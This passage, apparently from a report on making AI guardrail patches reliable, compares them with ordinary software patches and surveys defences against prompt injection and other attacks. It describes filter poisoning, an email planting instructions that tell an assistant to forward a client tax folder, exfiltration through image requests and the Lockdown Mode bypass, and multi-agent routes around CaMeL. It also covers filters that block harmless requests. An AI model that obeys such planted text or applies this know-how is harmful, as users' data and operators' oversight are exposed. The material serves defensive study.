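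A patch that arrives the next day is too late if a single successful attack can do unacceptable harm. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response suits failures that each do little damage. Anthropic relies on rapid response to guard against help with weapons because it expects that a person without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which gives the company time to notice and respond. It acknowledges that its protection is weaker where a small amount of help is enough.

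An operator can sort attacks by severity to decide which ones need a response overnight. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic may raise the final severity level if no quick fix exists. It also gave the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 a wider safety margin than those on earlier models. The wider margin works against attacks before anyone discovers them, but it also routinely blocks requests that are probably harmless.

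### False examples in the update process

A system that learns from attacks gives attackers some influence over what it learns. An attacker who knows that an operator trains its filter on reported jailbreaks can submit examples designed to spoil the training, which is known as poisoning.

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested data poisoning against the method from *Rapid Response*, which Anthropic has adopted as part of its safeguards. They controlled only 1% of the training data for a freely available filter. The method generates several variants of each attack, so 18 tampered examples were enough to reach that share. In one set of experiments, they made the filter block harmless requests of a chosen kind. It flagged up to 100% of requests in a certain format and 98% of questions about professional law. In another, they made it miss up to 96% of harmful requests that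 contained a chosen cue.

This kind of poisoning is hard to notice. In the five school and professional subjects that the researchers targeted, the filter wrongly blocked 78% of questions on average, compared with 4.7% in other subjects. An operator who tracked only the overall rate of false blocks could easily blame the increase on an overcautious update.

Huang and colleagues also tried two defences. A model that screened incoming examples missed about 10% of the tampered ones. Generating the variants with Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore hidden instructions, cut the false blocks on law questions from 98% to zero. But the researchers used fixed attacks in this test and expect stronger ones to get through. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks had already beaten Meta SecAlign on a different task.

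Huang and colleagues conclude that an update process can't be fast, generalise well and resist manipulation at once. Their experiments show that manipulation is a real danger, but not that the trade-off is unavoidable. Sangfor keeps a human check at the start of each round partly to make poisoning harder, and the check takes only two of the 16 to 24 hours. Sangfor's later checks might also catch harmless law questions labelled as harmful. Nobody has reported an attempt to poison its pipeline, though, and a person reading 30 examples could miss tampering that takes effect only when a model generates variants from them.

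Fast patching is harder to make reliable without human involvement. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guardrail that updates itself without human intervention every week or month, using newly released public datasets and its own results. An attacker might be able to influence it by publishing a dataset.

Suppose the shop trained a filter on customers' leak reports. A rival could submit a few dozen false reports that all mention refunds, and the filter might start blocking customers who ask for one. The engineers would catch this if they tested the filter on ordinary refund questions before each release. A cue that lets harmful requests through would be much harder to find, because they wouldn't know which words to test.

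## What does experience with ordinary software patches show?

Software companies have released urgent patches for decades, and researchers have counted how often those patches fail. A noticeable share of ordinary patches leave the flaw open or break something else, even though they should be easier to get right than patches to an AI system, because a programmer can read the code being changed.

### How organisations manage patches

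Much of the standard advice is for organisations that install other companies' software. In the United States it comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. The fourth version of NIST's guidance is Souppaya and Scarfone's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (2022).

A hospital with 5,000 computers, for example, needs an up-to-date inventory of its machines and their software, because it can't patch a program it doesn't know it has. When a new flaw appears, the hospital ranks the patch by how dangerous the flaw is and how important the affected machines are. Staff check that the patch really comes from the vendor and test it. They install it first on a few machines, known as canaries, and widen the rollout only if those keep working. Afterwards they verify that the patch took effect, and they keep checking, since restoring a machine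 from a backup can bring back the unpatched version. They also need a way to return to the old version, because a patch can alter security settings and introduce a new flaw while fixing the first.

For emergencies, Souppaya and Scarfone recommend the same approach on a much faster schedule, with a canary stage of a few minutes to a few hours. An AI operator that wants to release a fix by the next morning also has time for a canary stage of that length.

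When there is no patch yet, or the patch is faulty, the hospital needs an emergency mitigation, such as switching off a feature or disconnecting a machine from the network. It should set one deadline for installing the permanent fix and another for removing the mitigation. Most rapid patches to AI systems are mitigations of this kind. For example, the shop's sentence about other customers' orders makes a leak less likely, but the permanent fix is to add the missing check to the order lookup tool. Once the shop has repaired the tool, it should consider deleting the sentence, which may still be causing refusals when the man asks about his sister's scarf.

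### How often fixes fail

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes to four large operating systems, including Linux. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were wrong and had affected users. Among common types of bug, the hardest to fix correctly were those that depend on the order in which parts of a program run, and 39% of the fixes for these were wrong. The people who wrote and reviewed the bad fixes usually didn't know the code well enough, and in 27% of cases the programmer had never worked on the files involved. Urgent fixes often go to whoever is on call, who may well not know the code well enough either.

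Those were bugs of all kinds. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, looked only at security. They collected 4,080 code changes that fixed 3,094 known vulnerabilities in open-source projects, then searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same flaw or the same patch. For 440 of the vulnerabilities, or 14.2%, developers had made several changes spread over more than a day. Li and Paxson picked 50 of these at random and read them. In 26 cases the first patch had left part of the flaw open, and in 17 it had introduced a new error. Scaled up to all the vulnerabilities, that gives

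share of patches that were incomplete ≈ 0.142 × 26/50 ≈ 7%

share that caused a new error ≈ 0.142 × 17/50 ≈ 5%

Four patches had both problems, so 39 of the 50 had at least one, which works out to about 11% of all the security patches. Because the sample had only 50 patches, the share of incomplete patches could easily be anywhere from 5% to 9%. The true figures are probably higher, because Li and Paxson could find a follow-up only if the developer had mentioned the earlier patch. For the same reason, we can't conclude from their lower numbers that security patches are more reliable than the fixes Yin and colleagues studied.

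The median incomplete patch took half a year to complete, while the median patch that introduced a new error took about a month to fix. This is probably because users complain when a program stops working, but an incomplete patch looks like a complete one until somebody attacks it.

### How long to wait

An organisation that installs a patch on the first day may get a bad one. If it waits, other people will discover the bad patches, but attackers will have longer to use the flaw. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, turned this trade-off into a rule. If installing the patch costs next to nothing, an organisation should do it as soon as

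p_fail(t) × cost of a bad patch ≤ p_breach(t) × cost of a break-in

Here t is the number of days since the patch came out. As t increases, the chance that the patch is bad but nobody has found a problem with it yet (p_fail) falls, and the chance that an attacker gets in because the patch is missing (p_breach) rises.

To estimate how likely a patch is to be faulty, Beattie and colleagues checked 136 vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001, of which 112 had patches. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, about 18%, and three of the revised versions were also faulty. Half of the bad patches were discovered within 17.5 days, but one took 500 days.

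A patch with no complaints after 17.5 days therefore had about a 10% chance of being bad (10 of the remaining 102), down from 18% on the first day. If a break-in costs five times as much as a bad patch, the organisation should patch on the first day only if its chance of a break-in is at least about 3.6%, but after 17.5 days a 2% chance is enough.

Beattie and colleagues couldn't measure p_breach, which differs between organisations. As a rough guide, they suggested patching after 10 or 30 days, when bad patches were being discovered more slowly. They warned that with so little data, these points might be accidents of the sample. They also noted that waiting would work much less well if everyone did it, since somebody has to install the patch first. A staged rollout partly solves this problem, because the canaries are exposed to a bad patch first while the other machines wait hours instead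 of weeks.

Thirty days is now far too long to leave the most dangerous flaws unaddressed. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are already exploiting and gives federal agencies two weeks to deal with each new one.

### A fix for the wrong cause

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from letters, court testimony and government memos.

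The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Producing X-rays took a beam about 100 times as strong, with a metal target and a filter between it and the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous dose. Older machines had physical interlocks to prevent this, but AECL had replaced many of them with software checks.

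On 26 July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to continue, as operators routinely did, but the machine kept stopping and locked after the fifth stop. A technician found nothing wrong. A technician from AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. A typical single dose is about 200 rads.

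AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. They suspected one of the small switches that reported the turntable's position, so they deliberately introduced the errors such a switch might cause and found weaknesses in the design. They changed it so that one failed switch could no longer give the computer a wrong position, and added a software check on the turntable's movement. AECL then told hospitals that its analysis indicated an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. In its report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the company admitted that it could only suspect the cause.

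A consultant for the clinic had proposed adding a separate device to check the turntable's position without relying on the computer. This fix didn't require knowing the cause. Canada's radiation regulator also asked for the device, but AECL did not install it at the time.

That December, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip after treatment on a machine that AECL had modified in September. Hospital staff considered her chemotherapy as a possible cause and x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL told them that no malfunction could have caused the injury. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, given the claimed improvement, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". The claim about a fix made people at Yakima less watchful, but it is still a hypothesis that AI guardrails have the same effect.

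In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, quickly changed it to "e" for electrons and started the treatment. The machine displayed "Malfunction 54" and reported an underdose, but it had given the patient a massive overdose. He died of complications five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the error, and the hospital put it back into use on 7 April. On 11 April the same thing happened to another patient, who died within three weeks.

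The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. Leveson and Turner explain that the error occurred when the operator edited the prescription so quickly that one part of the program moved the turntable to suit the new entry while another kept the beam settings for the old one, and nothing checked that the two matched. An engineer at AECL couldn't reproduce the error until Hager explained how quickly to type.

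While AECL was still working on its fixes, a different software bug caused another overdose at Yakima in January 1987. AECL offered what an FDA memo called a "simple software fix", but the memo's author doubted it would be the last. In February the FDA declared the machine defective and asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable. It also told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment, and that recommendation stood until August. AECL also added a circuit that cuts the beam after one pulse if the radiation is too strong, whatever the software is doing. Leveson and Turner prefer this kind of fix because "there is always another software bug."

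An older model, the Therac-20, had the same bug as the machine at Tyler. At a training centre in Chicago, the bug had been blowing fuses for as long as the centre had owned its Therac-20, mostly when new students were learning to use it. The Therac-20 had independent protective circuits that kept the beam off, so the bug injured nobody there.

### An update that counted as data

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the core of Windows, where one error can crash the whole computer. New versions of the program go through extensive testing and a staged rollout. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files of patterns so that Falcon can recognise new kinds of attack quickly. The company treated these files as data, not code, and until July 2024 it released them without a staged rollout.

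CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of the files caused a crash. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of pattern. Its definition listed 21 values to compare, but Falcon supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because every pattern in the tests and the first several releases accepted anything as the 21st value, so Falcon never tried to read one. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a pattern that did check the 21st value. The software that checks new files approved the pattern because it relied on the definition, which listed 21 values. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

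A faulty CrowdStrike update sent Windows machines into a loop of crashing and restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) puts the number of affected machines at over 8.5 million. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

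CrowdStrike had done a good deal of testing, but none of it used a specific value in the position that caused the crash. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases. The company had also stress-tested the new type of pattern with an example that matched any value, and it treated that test as sufficient for later patterns. It now tests every position with a specific value and tests each new pattern before release. Falcon now checks the length of the list before reading from it, so a similar mismatch would not crash the computer. CrowdStrike also releases the files in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them. If it had sent the July file to 1% of the affected machines first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

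An AI operator could easily make the same mistake with a system prompt. Because a prompt edit is only text, the operator may skip the tests and staged rollout that a new model gets. Yet Grok's behaviour changed drastically in July 2025 with no change to the model.

### How AI patches compare

| | Ordinary software patch | Patch to an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault | Programmers can usually trace it to particular lines | Engineers can test prompt lines one by one, but can't point to a faulty line in the model |
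| Showing that the fix works | Reading the code can cover every possible input | Trials cover only a sample of inputs |
| Side effects | Mostly in the parts of the program that use the changed code | Potentially in any answer |
| Installation | Customers often decide when | The operator changes the system for everyone |
| Public record | A number, a severity score and often a link to the patch | Usually a company's own post, or nothing |

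Even when people can trace a fault, they may blame the wrong thing. AECL had the Therac-25's code but still suspected a switch. Once Hager could reproduce the error, the company could work out which part of the program caused it. When Grok praised Hitler, xAI ran experiments and identified three suspect lines in the prompt, but it couldn't examine the model to find out why they had that effect.

CrowdStrike can reasonably write that its July crash is "incapable of recurring", because the new check runs before every read, whatever the file contains. Nobody can say the same of a filter or a sentence in a prompt. Li and Paxson found that about 7% of security patches were incomplete, meaning that developers later had to finish the fix. Nearly every AI guardrail is incomplete by that standard. Nasr and colleagues got past all 12 of the defences they attacked, and the UK AI Security Institute found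 universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. The comparison is rough, because Li and Paxson counted only failures that developers had noticed and repaired, while the AI researchers went looking for failures. But the gap is much too wide for this difference in method to explain all of it.

Li and Paxson also found that security patches change less code than other bug fixes do. A small change can still do great harm, as CrowdStrike's file did, but a programmer can list the parts of a program that use the changed code and test those. No such list exists for a line in a system prompt. For example, when Anthropic limited the length of its coding assistant's replies, the assistant also wrote worse code.

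AI operators have an advantage over ordinary software vendors in getting patches installed. When OpenAI edits ChatGPT's system prompt, no user stays on the old version, whereas a hospital may put off installing a software patch for months. The delay is especially dangerous with open-source software, where the patch is public. For more than half of the vulnerabilities that Li and Paxson studied, the fix was visible in the project's code over a week before anyone announced the flaw. An attacker could read the fix, work out what it repaired and attack everyone who hadn't yet updated.

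An operator can also undo a patch to an AI system without changing anything on users' computers. xAI could switch off the @grok account's replies centrally, and the rollback of GPT-4o, though it took a day, didn't require customers to install anything. With ordinary software, a computer that crashes whenever it starts may be unable to download a correction.

The drawback is that users can't choose to wait. Beattie and colleagues advised organisations to let others try a patch first, but people who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025 couldn't put off the flattering update. The shop can't wait either when its supplier changes a filter. A company also loses central control once it publishes a model for download, because it can't patch the copies and their owners can remove the safeguards.

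### Who keeps the record

Li and Paxson could count failed patches only because software flaws are publicly recorded. Someone who finds a flaw can request an identifier called a CVE number. After the flaw becomes public, the US National Vulnerability Database lists it with a description, a severity score and the software affected. The finder normally tells the developers privately and waits before making the flaw public, so that the developers can prepare a patch before attackers learn of it. By the time the vulnerabilities in the study became public, developers had fixed 79% of them.

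There seems to be no comparable record for the behaviour of AI systems. A bug in the ordinary software around a model can get a CVE number, but a jailbreak or a recurring harmful behaviour usually doesn't. OWASP's lists describe kinds of risk, not individual flaws. Mindgard told journalists about its 2026 jailbreak after getting little response from the companies.

Part of the difficulty is technical. A CVE entry names the affected versions of a program, but an operator can change a chatbot overnight without giving users a version number. Software researchers can usually publish the details of a flaw once a patch is out, but there may never be a safe time to publish a jailbreak. Even after a patch, a slightly altered prompt may still work, and the original may work on another company's model, so publishing the exact wording could help attackers more than anyone else.

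An operator could leave out the wording and still publish what failed, when it changed the system, what it tested, how often the failure occurred before and after, and whether it came back. It could rank the entries using Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks. Without records like these, nobody can calculate what share of AI patches were incomplete or broke something else, which Li and Paxson did for software patches using public data.

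## What makes a fix hold under attack?

Ana is an accountant with an AI assistant that can read her email, search her files and send messages. She asks it to find yesterday's meeting notes in her inbox and send them to ben@example.com. The inbox also contains an email in which a stranger tells the assistant to forward everything in her client tax folder to another address. The model receives Ana's request and the stranger's instruction as parts of one long text, and it may act on both.

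The operator could try to teach the system to recognise such messages, using a filter, further training or an instruction in the system prompt. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who keep revising their wording get past most defences of this kind. The operator could instead assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and change the system so that a fooled model can do little harm.

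### The cure for SQL injection

An older problem, SQL injection, shows what a complete cure looks like. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose the shop's website has a box for an order number, and the program pastes whatever the customer types onto the end of a command:

SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = 1042

A customer who types "1042 OR 1=1" as an order number gets every order in the database, because 1=1 is always true and nothing in the query marks the last few characters as the customer's input. A filter could block the word "OR", but there are many other ways to write the same attack.

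The fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder, and sends the customer's text separately. The database parses the command before it fills in the placeholder, so the text can only be a value to look up, however it is worded. If a customer enters "1042 OR 1=1", the database searches for an order with that number and finds none.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection has no equivalent cure. He argued that a database handles commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can put marks around the stranger's email or train the model to give Ana's words priority. Both methods add a distinction that the model doesn't inherently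 make, so they make a successful attack less likely but don't rule it out.

David C bases this argument on how current models work, and he says only that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection was. Someone may yet build a model that keeps instructions and data apart.

Until then, he recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker lacks. Ana's assistant has permission to send her files, so a stranger who lacks that permission works through the assistant. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model, David C thinks designers should assume that an attacker can do anything the model's tools can do, and limit the tools with safeguards that don't rely on a model. If the remaining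 risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong technology.

### Limiting what a fooled assistant can do

The simplest safeguard is to remove a capability. If the assistant can't send anything, Ana has to email Ben herself, but the worst the stranger's line can do is spoil the notes. But the operator has to find every way data can leave, including ones less obvious than email. For example, when a chat program displays an image from the web, it requests the image from an address, and that address can carry private data to whoever runs the server.

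Willison (2026) describes the danger as a trifecta of private data, text from strangers, and a way to send data out. An attacker who wants to steal files needs all three. Willison thinks the third is by far the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. That seems right for Ana, whose assistant would be pointless if it couldn't read her mail.

Least privilege means giving a program only the access that its task requires. An assistant looking for meeting notes in an inbox doesn't need access to the tax folder. David C quotes a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, while a model processes text from someone, its rights drop to that person's. The stranger can't open Ana's files or send mail from her account, so an assistant reading the stranger's message can't either. Applied literally, the rule would also stop the assistant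 from emailing Ben whenever it had read a newsletter.

The operator could instead have Ana approve each message before it goes out, but this works only if she reads what she approves. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn of prompt fatigue, in which people approve warnings by reflex. They propose no prompt for reading a calendar, a light confirmation for moving a file because of untrusted text, and strong approval for sending email or money. Even a careful person will miss some malicious requests, so an attacker who can make enough of them reach Ana will probably have one approved. The approval box should also show the real recipient and attachments, taken from the software, because a fooled model might describe the message as routine.

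A check in ordinary code applies the same rule every time. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) describes an agent whose model first sees only the user's request and lists the actions that will change anything, such as sending one email. Text the agent reads later can't add to the list. Before each action, code checks that the recipient, amount or destination exactly matches something in the request. If Ana asks the agent to email Ben and types his address, the email goes out. If she writes "my business partner" instead and the address appears only in an old message, the program has to ask her first.

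Xu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, chat and travel accounts, with attacks planted in what the agent reads. Across 15 freely available models, none of 13,935 attacks succeeded against protected agents, while 2,322 succeeded against agents with no defence. The check blocks these attacks by design, because it works the same way whether or not the planted text has influenced the model. The count excludes attacks that only try to put a sentence in the agent's answer, which the check can't stop. Without attacks, protected agents completed 28% of tasks, compared with 59% for unprotected ones. Most of the models were small and often produced poor plans.

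Who writes the rule affects whether the fix holds. Xu and colleagues also tested Progent, a defence in which the agent's own model writes the policy that code then enforces. Progent let through 676 attacks because the models wrote policies that allowed them.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates the part of an agent that plans from the part that reads untrusted text. It uses two language models. The planner sees Ana's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. Simplified, it might look like this:

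```
emails = get_emails(folder="inbox")
notes = reader("Extract yesterday's meeting notes", emails)
send_email(to="ben@example.com", body=notes)
```

The other model, the reader, processes the emails but has no tools and can only return a value, here the text called "notes". The stranger's line may well fool the reader, and Ben might get a strange sentence in his notes. But nothing the reader returns can cause the files to be sent, because the planner never sees the stranger's line and the program has no step that opens the tax folder.

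*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. Trusted information, including the user's request, determines every sequence of tool calls the agent could make. Untrusted text can affect which planned branch the program takes, but it can't add a new one.

That isn't enough if the plan relies on untrusted text. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to send a tax file "to the address in Ben's last email". A forged email from "Ben" could supply the stranger's address, and the program would send the file there while running exactly as written. CaMeL therefore has a second layer. The software that runs the program labels each value with where it came from and who may see it, and keeps the labels when the program combines values. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy written in ordinary code. A policy might forbid sending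 private data to anyone who isn't already allowed to read it.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses AgentDojo's banking tasks to estimate how much each layer contributes. In 97 of 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool that the plan would never call, so separating the planner from the reader should normally be enough to stop it. In the other 47, the defense depended on the policies.

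### What CaMeL costs

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL originally completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. Later tests by other researchers mostly found lower rates. These include the tests in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which used newly constructed attacks.

| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, five commercial models, no policies | 21.6 points fewer than without CaMeL | 0.2%, down from 12.9% |
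| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, with policies | 18 of 48 attempts | None |
| Xu and colleagues, 15 open models, with policies | 24.9%, down from 59.4% | 0.14%, down from 16.7% |
| *The Devil is in the Context*, new attacks | 27.5% | 2.5%, down from 17.5% |

The tests differ too much to rank the rows, and the two figures from Peters-Gill and colleagues come from different sets of tasks. But the results consistently show that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks and also blocks many legitimate tasks.

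Some of the loss comes from weak planners. On one of the small models Xu and colleagues tested, CaMeL had no runnable program in 68% of attempts. For the two strongest models Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points instead of 21.6. This part of the loss should keep shrinking as models get better at writing programs.

The rest of the loss is harder to remove. Sometimes the need for a step becomes clear only after the agent has read something, and CaMeL's planner has no access to that text, so it can't add the step. Turning on the policies also halved the number of completed tasks in the banking tests, because some tasks require actions that a strict policy forbids, such as paying a bill according to the instructions in a file.

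CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task. Xu and colleagues counted about 94,000 tokens per task with CaMeL and 28,000 without.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the same tests with no defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that strong models don't need one. The benchmark's attacks may be too weak, and in a large public competition, adaptive attackers found successful injections against every leading model included. In *The Devil is in the Context*, a filter called PromptArmor let through 7.5% of attacks, compared with 2.5% for CaMeL, but kept 90% of the agent's usefulness. The filter may be the better choice for an assistant that only sorts newsletters. If the assistant handles client tax files, an attacker has good reason to keep trying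 until one message gets past the filter, and a fixed set of test cases doesn't measure how well it withstands repeated attempts.

### Outside CaMeL's guarantee

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, says that CaMeL depends on the user's request being trustworthy and the policies being written correctly. If Ana pastes a paragraph from a website into her request, the planner treats it as her own words. Tallam and Miller add that a company with hundreds of tools needs hundreds of policies, which can easily become inconsistent.

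The guarantee also doesn't cover what a message contains. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an agent that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can change the schedule the agent sends, though not who receives it.

False information can also push the program down the wrong planned branch. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner has to anticipate what might appear, so its programs contain about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The adapted agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Text on the screen could not give it new instructions, but a fake cookie notice could make it click an advertisement, because the plan included a step for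 dismissing cookie notices.

The guarantee can fail when agents work together. Suppose Ana's assistant delegates sending mail to a separate mail agent, and both use CaMeL. The assistant includes the notes, with the stranger's line, in its instruction to the mail agent. The mail agent's planner treats that instruction as coming from its user, so it treats the stranger's line as a trusted command. Peters-Gill and colleagues produced this failure with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. All the attacks that still succeeded in their larger test worked this way. Their extended version of CaMeL sends untrusted values through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't see. It stopped every attack in the test, but task completion fell by about another three points.

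The software that tracks the labels can also have faults. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL sometimes leaves a value marked as public when it depends on a secret through a step that the program skipped. They built a replacement in which a proof-checking program verifies the tracking rules. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. It completed more tasks partly because the planner can mark a particular value as trusted, and both successful attacks exploited this. The user had asked the agent to make a payment as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file, which the tracking rules couldn't prevent because they restrict where data may go and don't check whether a bill is genuine. Another extension, *CaMeLoT* (2026), adds checks on the plan before it runs.

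### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has released a simpler design of this kind called Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts how data can leave a conversation. According to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the company launched it for enterprise plans on 13 February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June.

With the setting on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It doesn't show images from the web in its replies or download files, and features such as Deep Research and Agent Mode are off. OpenAI describes the restrictions as deterministic, meaning that fixed rules apply them rather than a model deciding case by case. Willison regards this as the setting's main strength, because an attacker can't get a blocked request through by persuading a model. He also points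 out that the setting's existence implies that ChatGPT's defaults don't robustly protect against a determined data thief.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* says the setting is meant to block the last stage of an attack, when data leaves, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it always will. A hidden instruction can still reach the model and make its answer wrong. The setting doesn't affect Codex, the coding tool. In company workspaces, it doesn't automatically switch off connected apps, so if an administrator leaves an email app's "send" action on, Ana's original problem remains.

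The security company Check Point found a way around the setting. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), the weakness was in a feature that previews web pages inside the chat. Content opened through it could escape the restrictions and send out chat data. In the desktop app, this could happen without a click from the user. OpenAI fixed the weakness on 18 September, about seven weeks before the details became public. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI made the change on its own servers.

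Lockdown Mode depended on its restrictions covering every route out of the application, and one route wasn't covered. The rule was sound, and programmers could trace the failure to one feature's permissions, an ordinary software fault that didn't involve the model's judgement. Once that route is closed, an attacker can't reopen it by rewording a prompt, which is how Mindgard got around OpenAI's image patch. But closing one route doesn't show that there are no others, and each feature that OpenAI adds to ChatGPT could create one. OpenAI therefore has to test every new feature against the rule, even those that seem unrelated to security.

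### Harms that consist of words or pictures

All these designs protect actions and flows of data. They work because a programmer can write down what must not happen, such as sending a tax file to an address Ana never approved. No one can write a comparable rule for bad medical advice, because the harm is in the reply itself and can depend on who is asking.

Abusive images are similar. xAI could have removed photo editing from Grok altogether with a fixed rule. If the feature stays, something has to judge whether a picture humiliates the person in it. Code could check whether that person has recorded their consent, but matching a face to the record would take a model. Operators have to rely on trained filters and the model's own refusals for such harms, and both have weaknesses that adaptive attackers exploit.

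Ana's assistant needs both kinds of protection. A check on recipients stops it from sending her files to the stranger, but the stranger's message could still make the assistant tell her that a client has new bank details. She might then send money to the new account herself. Only a model or a person can notice that the claim is suspicious.

### When to call a change an engineering fix

Operators often describe any patch as a fix. Four criteria would justify calling it an engineering fix:

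- It names the cause. "The assistant forwarded a file" describes the failure. The cause is that text from strangers could determine where the assistant sent files.
- It states the attacker. For Ana, that is someone who can send her email but can't log in to her account or change the software.
- It has a property that holds even if the model errs. Here, the assistant sends files only to addresses that Ana has typed or approved, whatever the model generates.
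- People have tried to break it. They should know the design, and they should look for routes around the check as well as wordings that fool the model.

The shop's instruction about other customers' orders lacks the property because it works only if the model follows it. The one-line check in the order lookup tool has the property, and it would also meet the last criterion once someone had signed in as one customer and tried every way of reaching another customer's orders.

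Lockdown Mode meets all four, even though Check Point got past it. OpenAI had stated clearly what the setting should prevent, so outsiders could show that it didn't, and the company could then repair the faulty part. CaMeL meets them for a single agent, but not for several agents that pass instructions to each other. A filter that blocks 99% of malicious emails doesn't qualify, however good its test results are. It may still be worth running before the recipient check, because it would catch some of the false claims about bank details that the check lets through.

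## When should a system be restricted or withdrawn instead?

An engineering fix can take weeks, and for some kinds of harmful text or images one may never exist. Until a fix is ready, the operator must keep the whole system running behind a patch, switch off part of it, return to an earlier version, or withdraw it.

### From blocking a few users to shutting down

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what a developer can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. It focuses on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but most of its measures would also work on the shop's assistant. The paper sorts the measures into five classes.

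| Class | On the shop's assistant | What the shop needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block accounts that asked for strangers' orders, or serve only approved accounts | Accounts that people can't easily replace, and a list of who must keep access |
| Limits on frequency | Allow ten lookups an hour | A count for each account, and a figure for normal use |
| Limits on features | Filter addresses out of replies, or end conversations sooner | Filters and switches that engineers have already tried |
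| Limits on uses | Answer questions about products but not about orders | Terms of service that allow the change |
| Shutdown | Take the assistant off the website | Another way to serve customers, and someone with the authority to decide |

Their list includes an output filter, so patching and restricting overlap. But a filter has to recognise each bad reply, while an assistant with no access to orders can't reveal them, whatever it says.

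Much of the preparation concerns people and contracts. O'Brien and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds for action in advance and writing down who may act on them. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model starts giving strange answers at 1 a.m., and by 5 a.m. the security team suspects a hack. The chief executive is asleep, but the written plan lets the team's leader shut the model down without the executive's approval.

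They also want developers to agree on a fallback with customers whose work affects people's safety. This could be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. A developer could then limit access for everyone except, for example, the emergency services. In another invented case, the company considers keeping a list of approved accounts but decides against it because the attackers might break into them. All these measures require the developer to control access, so they are largely unenforceable once a model is free to download.

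### Why operators prefer a patch

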